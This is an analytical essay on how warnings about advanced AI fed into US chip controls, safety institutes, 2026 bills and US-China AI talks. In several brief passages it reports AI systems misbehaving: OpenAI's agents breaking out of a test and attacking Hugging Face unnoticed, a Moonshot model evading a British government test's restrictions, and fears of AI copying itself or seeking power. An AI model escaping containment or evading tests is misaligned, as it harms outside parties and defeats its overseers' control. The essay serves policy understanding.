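Even if incentives and verification determine the outcome, some incentives depend on what people believe. Shared fear can grow when scientists explain a danger well, and Scharre and Lamberth define a weapon's horribleness by how people perceive it. A leader who fears the technology more may also accept more intrusive inspections to control it.

Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections between 1983 and 1987. Coe and Vaynman attribute this largely to the Politburo's conclusion that the army was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. Better inspection procedures helped, but the leaders also came to see the same degree of exposure as less dangerous. A change of leader can allow such a shift. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that political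 uncertainty at home can make arms control possible.

Talk of winning the AI race can also make agreement harder, because it raises the technology's perceived military value and makes foreign inspectors look more like spies.

Warning that AI is a security threat cannot reduce the number of countries with drones or make a military training run look different from a civilian one. At most, it might persuade governments to fund work on better verification methods. A frightened enough American president might let Chinese inspectors into a data centre, but the inspectors would still need a way to find out what its chips were doing without learning how to build the model.

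## How governments and companies used safety advocates' warnings

By 2023, warnings about advanced AI had reached several governments, which then acted very differently. A warning probably had some influence if an official quoted it or hired the people who gave it. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because many other things happened in the few months between a warning and a policy.

### The first chip controls

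In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The ban aimed to deny China the technology and placed no new limits on American developers. Officials justified it by citing Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, and did not mention AI escaping human control.

Safety advocates were linked to the controls more through people and ideas than through wording. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House technology advisers. CSET and the research organisation RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy,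 a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 officials and researchers wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general. Then, he writes, they focused on the risk that China would misuse AI or be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right, the warnings had shifted from the technology to China before ChatGPT existed.

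Safety advocates have also used officials' security language. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Amodei used almost the same words four years later when he explained how democracies could slow down. He may not have taken the wording from Sullivan, but an aim that officials had adopted for competition had become part of an argument for caution.

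The administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost of developing AI in China and pushed companies to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls.

In January 2025 Biden's officials added a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration withdrew in May. Nvidia had opposed the system, arguing that strict controls would send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Both sides could therefore say they were protecting America's lead over China.

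### From one sentence to a British institute

The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is a clear case of humanity securitization because it names no rival state.

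Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded to it within about a day of its publication and quoted it in a speech in October, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

Sunak's government had already set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, so the statement can't have prompted the funding. But the taskforce was originally meant partly to build up Britain's AI industry. In June the government put Ian Hogarth in charge, an investor who had publicly called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and the taskforce became mainly a safety body. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Advocates seem to have influenced the taskforce's purpose.

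At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no limits on anyone. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models, though the institute had no power to block a release. The result was a weak form of unilateral safeguards.

The United States announced its own institute at the same time. Days earlier, Biden's executive order had used the Defense Production Act, a national security law from the Korean War, to require American companies to report on their largest training runs. Politico reported that RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022, played a key role in drafting the order. Some of the same people and organisations thus supported both denial and safeguards.

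Not everyone in Washington accepted the advocates' meaning of "existential". Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the summit, described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly argues that talk of future superintelligence drew governments' attention away from people AI already harms, for instance through workplace surveillance.

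### A Manhattan Project and two new names

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Against Racing to AGI*). Aschenbrenner, who had published his essay five months earlier, also treated AGI as a prize that one country might win. The evidence that his essay influenced the commission is mostly timing. The commission had other sources for such ideas, since one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of the defence company Palantir.

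The proposal clearly called for a race, but Congress did not adopt it. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It was not the crash programme for AGI that the commission had wanted.

The safety institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would leave out bias and free speech and concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Safety advocates had long stressed those dangers, so they lost less from the change than people worried about discrimination did. The institute continued to test models, and in this case "security" still meant unilateral safeguards.

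In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre kept testing American models with companies' agreement, but it was also assigned to look for dangers in foreign ones. It produced the unfavourable comparison of DeepSeek with American models that Anthropic later cited as a reason to stay ahead. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the government has since renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

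The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory "imperative". Most of it concerned how to race, by removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American AI abroad. It also included better enforcement of chip controls, government tests of advanced models for national security risks, and research on controlling AI. Safety advocates had asked for measures like these, but so had others, and the plan presented them as ways to help America win.

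Companies had a more visible influence on the plan. Abiri recounts that, in their advice to the government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. But Trump had made American dominance his official goal before he asked for advice, so the companies were advising a government that already agreed with them.

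### How companies combined the two warnings

American companies used China as an argument against regulation well before 2023. Testifying before the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues later published as *When the chips are down* (2026).

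Other companies used concern about China to sell products. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Both won large military contracts, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

After ChatGPT's release, some executives warned about both AI and China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2023 that powerful models should need licences, and signed the extinction statement two weeks later. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that if China led in AI, it would build new cyberweapons and force American companies to share their users' data. He also asked for large investments in data centres and power. Werner points out that the "we" in Altman's article seems to mean both Altman and the United States.

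A company that wants public support can use both the warning about the technology and the warning about a rival. The first suggests that its product will be extremely powerful, and the second gives the government a reason to want an American company to build it. The two fears can cancel each other out in game theory, but in lobbying both can support a request for more electricity, more contracts or lighter rules.

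*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often raised competition between countries. Some of these witnesses also accepted a need for regulation. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for instance, wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself.

Alexandr Wang issued both kinds of warning. In January 2025, while he still ran Scale AI, he told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he, Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan for restraint through threats of sabotage. Hendrycks had also organised the extinction statement, so advocates of restraint and promoters of the race sometimes worked closely together.

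Anthropic combines the warnings differently, since it wants both safety rules and tighter chip controls. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September 2026, "You cannot do safety from second place", according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. The belief may be sincere, but it also makes everyone's safety depend on the success of American companies.

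Lobbyists seem to think that mentioning China works. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". These are impressions, one of them from an investor with money at stake. Opponents of California's AI safety bill also used ordinary economic arguments, so it is hard to say how much mentioning China helped them.

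Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story also obscures who is competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and racing each other.

### Warnings and replies in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share advanced models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. His administration had promised to remove safeguards, but it adopted this one unilaterally. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to alarm at the models themselves, which suggests that new capabilities influenced the administration more than advocates' wording did.

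In July more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned that development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days after the disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system.

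Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Safety advocates clearly influenced Sanders. He quoted the scientists' letter word for word, as NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) shows, and the campaign group ControlAI advised him on the bill. He called AI "an existential threat to humanity" that "must be treated as such".

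In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare their bill's maximum penalty of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They want international agreements, but also export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Their definition of the danger includes AI that could overthrow the American government. So although the bill is written to protect humanity, it also relies partly on national security and on denying the technology to others. If the bill passed, the United States would begin the pause without agreement from any other country.

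About a week later, an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction made headlines, and Amodei called for a slower pace. Trump called the growing fear a "hoax" and wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, implying that the people giving the warnings were helping China. Senator Cruz, who preferred that any killer robots be American, accepted the advocates' view that AI is dangerous but still treated China as the threat.

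On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord that calls for companies to assess their models with internal and external auditors. Seventeen days earlier, Amodei, one of the signers, had asked for outside evaluators inside every leading company, and his request may have influenced the accord. But an auditor the company hires is a weaker check than an evaluator with an employee's access.

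Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that the vice president and treasury secretary are members. Although its leadership comes from the intelligence services, its first known work has been on safeguards. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters) reports that, at a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

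MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the administration now says "super intelligence" where others say AI, and that Trump has declared himself "100% in favor" of it. Safety advocates had used the word for a machine that might kill everyone. Companies had also used it for their goal, so Trump may not have taken it from the advocates, but their fear did not spread with the word.

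### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take control in January 2027.

AI played some part in the election result. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters named other issues, such as the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that this was not "the AI election", but he expects the result to make strong safety laws much more likely.

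Many voters were worried about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres, though Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 were in Ohio and that some only changed approval or zoning rules. These everyday concerns may therefore have helped the prospects of safety laws more than fear of extinction did, as people who want to keep AI in ordinary politics would hope.

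By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the House had voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation only 18 months before. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which Hashim and his colleagues say the Trump administration in effect already requires.

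None of these bills is law. Democrats still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires, and Trump could veto whatever passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best odds to measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and chip export controls. Export controls may therefore remain easier to pass than rules for American developers.

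### Did advocates help start a race or win safeguards?

The table sorts the main steps by outcome and by how well the evidence connects them to safety advocates.

| Step | Outcome | Link to safety advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Denial | People and ideas, but not the official reasons |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Unilateral safeguards | Reported help from RAND with drafting |
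| British summit and institute, 2023 | Unilateral safeguards | Sunak quoted the extinction statement |
| Manhattan Project proposal, 2024 | Racing, not adopted | Timing and similar ideas |
| British institute's new name, 2025 | Unilateral safeguards continued | Similar priorities |
| American institute's new name, 2025 | Weaker commitment to safeguards | None found |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Mostly racing, with some denial and safeguards | Some similar requests; companies' influence is clearer |
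| White House accord, 2026 | Unilateral safeguards, voluntary | Timing and similarity to Amodei's proposal |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, 2026 | Unilateral safeguards, not passed | Direct quotation and advice |

The table includes no examples of mutual restraint. The warnings are most clearly linked to safeguards, but this may be misleading, because a government that wants to race has little reason to quote people who warned against racing.

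Some critics think that advocates supplied the arguments for a race. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, officials adopted the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it lasting dominance. People worried about AI had discussed these ideas for years. Anyone who believes them has a strong reason to fear coming second. Axios journalists later wrote that in private, Biden's senior officials always returned to the goal of keeping China from getting ahead. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to speed up AGI, partly by interesting people in it and helping to inspire OpenAI.

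Khlaaf and Myers West also blame talk of existential risk for weaker safety standards in military AI. But advocates did not start the rivalry with China. The Chinese plan of 2017, Zuckerberg's testimony and the Pentagon's interest all came before their warnings reached most politicians. Advocates probably contributed more to the belief that AGI would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage, and so to the chip controls, than to the later campaign against regulation.

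Defenders of the safety advocates reply that there would have been fewer safeguards without the warnings. The British institute is good evidence for this, because the government repurposed money it had already promised. The American evidence is weaker, because Congress heard warnings for three years without passing a major law on advanced AI, and the push for binding rules grew much stronger after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

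Still, legislators who wanted to respond to the attack could use advocates' existing proposals for testing, audits and incident reports. Without those proposals, they might have treated it as an ordinary computer security failure. Both verdicts can be partly true, since the same warnings reached some officials who feared the technology and others who feared China.

Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates about what to do next. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI, while others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. The second group will find it easier to work with companies and national security officials, but its argument is also easier to use in favour of a race.

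## How the United States and China have framed AI, and what they have agreed

Chinese leaders also call AI a security matter, but the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety and is part of the words for both "seat belt" and "national security". In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, according to the website of Qiushi (2026), the Communist Party's main theory journal. Most translators would write "safe" there. But *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, uses "secure and controllable" for a very similar phrase from the speech.

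The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety", which in English suggests a hazard to manage, and "security", which suggests an enemy. Counting how often the word occurs in Chinese documents would therefore reveal little about which meaning an official intends. It is more useful to ask what the official wants to protect, and from whom.

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng, in his 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government had securitized AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He thought an old anxiety about falling behind in technology and the Party's need to protect its rule had helped put AI on the security agenda. Chinese leaders can act without a parliament's permission, but they need provincial officials to spend money and companies to build things. If Zeng is right, much of the early security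 language was meant to get more AI built.

### What Chinese officials want to protect

Chinese officials want to protect the Party's rule, among other things. In an essay in September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI, including a risk to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He was concerned about hostile use of AI (Business Standard, 2026, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*). He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). This is national securitization, much like the American kind, except that here China treats American AI as the threat.

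Social order is a closely related concern. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations, and didn't mention human extinction. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, made a similar argument in late November on the front page of the Party newspaper *Study Times*. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he warned that faked content and "cognitive manipulation" could damage social trust, change the public's emotional state and interfere with government decisions.

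Fu's main remedy was a national network that would use AI to combine data from many government bodies and watch for technological, financial and biological threats in real time. He also asked for stronger central Party leadership and less dependence on foreign technology. Wæver had worried that security language would give the state more control, and Fu's plan would also expand the state's use of AI.

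Other writers in the Party press see too little AI as the danger, because they want to protect national development. In October, the engineer Liu Yunjie wrote in *Qiushi* that computing power "is a matter of national security", because a shortage would hold back industry and defence. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* describes his plan to link computing centres across the country so they could work together despite China's limited supply of advanced chips. Liu cited tests in which centres 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) had warned in another Party periodical, *Hongqi Wengao*, that misunderstandings about AI, including panic about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. He considered dependence on others for high-end training chips one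 of China's main weaknesses.

Some Chinese officials want humans to keep control of AI. In September 2024 China's internet regulator guided the release of a safety framework that said future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

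These guidelines are unilateral safeguards, since they apply to China's own developers whatever the United States does. They are better evidence of concern about AI itself than any speech, though it is unclear how strictly officials enforce them. The other three concerns are mostly reasons for surveillance, self-reliance and more computing power.

### How far do the warnings signal policy?

Xi's statements carry the most authority but are the hardest to turn into policy. CBS News reports that he warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI and said in July that countries must ensure it is "always under human control". In the July speech, he also compared AI to a fine horse that should run "both fast and steadily". The commentary on Qiushi's website explained that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is reckless. This is risk framing, and it gives a Chinese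 regulator no reason to stop a company from training a larger model.

Observers have interpreted Chen's essay differently. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that it accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about growing risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees increasing concern about loss of control in official speeches and documents, and thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says the Party would certainly dislike an AI that undermined its rule, but that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly while at a disadvantage.

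Remler's caution seems justified. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chen fears runaway AI, while Business Standard reports that he fears hostile use. China has a reason to negotiate about everyone's systems, including its own, if a system might escape, but a reason to build defences if enemies might use AI against the Party. Chen runs the ministry responsible for finding enemies, so he might be expected to stress them. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, suggests that competition and fear are compatible in China, because the AI race there is inseparable from the aim of preserving Party control.

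The strongest warning about AI itself appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who proposed "AI safety in parallel", considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Others may see the warning as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers think "intelligence explosion" means something looser, an "intelligence burst".

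In another essay in the same issue, Zhou Guoping (2026) argued that AI is a machine, not a new species, and that there are no clear signs it will become conscious. In July *Qiushi* had published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, with a Chinese title meaning roughly that technology should always remain a human tool (English translation in Sinocism, 2026). The journal may simply be airing several views, so there is reason not to treat every article in it as policy. Still, an essay about AI threatening human survival is now acceptable there, which makes it easier for officials to raise the subject.

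Chinese experts also disagree with each other. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not the author of the securitization study), told 人民日报 (2026), the Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and secure safety first. China Daily printed the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), noting that the views were not necessarily its own. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, argued nearly the opposite at a forum in Hong Kong. According to the Russian news site SIA, he said that development mattered most and that fear was no reason to restrict it. He would limit only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. That exception covers much of what Zeng Yi fears, so the two may disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

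### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also asked democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay appeared, China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. It also accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

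One ministry had described AI as a threat to the regime, and the next day another objected to talk of threats. These positions are consistent if the second ministry was objecting to how the United States portrays China. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Amodei's proposal made that suspicion plausible because it combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls on China. A Chinese official who fully shared his fear of AI could still have refused the proposal.

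Chinese officials and commentators also object that the United States calls too many things matters of national security. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that countries should oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others. This resembles Wæver's criticism of security language, though Chen and Liu stretch the concept a good deal themselves. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real possibility and blamed American policymakers for paying too little attention to safety. But the problem isn't only American, since in August a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot got around the restrictions of a British government test.

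In late November, *Global Times* attacked a *New York Times* opinion article that predicted China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. *Global Times* contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to slow AI development "arbitrarily". Official statements offer little support for Americans who hope that fear will soon make China stop without an agreement.

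### What the two governments agreed before November

The clearest agreement came before most of these warnings. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It counts as a very narrow form of mutual restraint. Their officials had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May.

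Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced that they had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on the subject. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) described this as restarting official talks. The center had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019. Trump said that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but the White House did not confirm a new dialogue, according to an analysis cited by CBS News.

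The first session was supposed to take place before Xi's visit to Washington in September. A week before the visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that this looked "entirely unlikely". Trump's advisers were still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify an agreement.

At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese accounts still use "artificial intelligence". Without a shared term, officials may have trouble agreeing which systems a rule would cover.

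An incident channel could be useful without limiting either country. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think that the American government had ordered the attack. A quick message from Washington could explain the accident and help China stop it. But Washington can't send that message if the company hasn't noticed the escape, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face alerted it.

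Trump did not present the channel as a first step towards restraint. He told reporters after the summit that China wanted "to stop our progress", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

### One week in November

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to send such chips to Brazil or to any of four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. This is a policy of denial, and it addresses one of the gaps Anthropic had complained about in May.

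China's commerce ministry said on Tuesday that it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China had recently taken such countermeasures when the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025. It responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both countries then shelved these measures as part of a trade truce.

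The new chip rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest restrictions, sat beside Trump. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. That account did not mention chips, and the White House had not published its own when journalists reported on the meeting.

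Trump's remarks that week are difficult to reconcile. On Thursday he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. According to jacquesthibs, he said on Friday that they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails". He may have opposed only rules set by an international body, and not a deal between two countries. He didn't say what the guardrails would be.

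Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This agreement covers many more decisions than the nuclear promise of 2024 but is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a machine's list of targets without reading it.

| Date | Step | Outcome | How the records compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
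| November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Mutual restraint, narrow and unverified | Both governments recorded it |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | None of the four | China announced it; the White House did not confirm it |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and a dialogue set for November | None of the four | Both announced the channel; the White House also claimed agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
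| 16 November 2026 | American chip rule | Denial | Washington imposed it; Beijing objected |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | None of the four | China published an account; the American one was still missing when journalists reported on the meeting |
| 20 November 2026 | Remarks on guardrails and military decisions | Possible mutual restraint, no terms | Trump and Bessent described agreements; China's record gives little more detail |

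There is no public sign that the AI dialogue scheduled for November took place. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions only strengthening communication, and press reports of the summit mention no separate session. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the Chinese could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

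### Is this early arms control?

Rivals can hurt each other and still agree on a limit that suits them both, so the chip rule doesn't prove that the talks are empty. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and less than three weeks later Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow.

The incident channel also has a Cold War precedent. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline for their leaders to use in an emergency. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. An optimist could see the AI channel as a similar first step toward further agreements.

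On AI, the United States and China have a promise about nuclear weapons, a channel for emergencies and a planned dialogue that has apparently not begun. For now these mostly provide for talks rather than limits, though they might reduce the chance that an accident starts a war. The two governments have not published a proposed limit on training, a list of forbidden abilities or a definition of an incident. American and Soviet negotiators, by contrast, began discussing a test ban in 1958 and even argued over the number of inspections. By 1972 they were bargaining over how many missiles each side could keep.

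The chip rule may also make a limit on AI harder to reach. Chip controls are meant to affect China's position in the same technology that the two governments would have to limit, whereas mining harbours did not change the number of Soviet missiles. A freeze agreed while China was well behind could keep it behind, much as an early missile freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. That supports Remler's doubts. Chan could reply that a country losing a race has the most to gain from stopping it if the leader stops too, but Trump has said that the United States won't.

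Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reports from Shenzhen do not mention any AI agreement ready for them to sign there. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects Beijing to concentrate on preventing more export controls. The trade truce expires on 10 January. If the leaders set a new date for the AI dialogue and their officials keep to it, the meeting will apparently be the first official US-Chinese one devoted to AI since Geneva in 2024.
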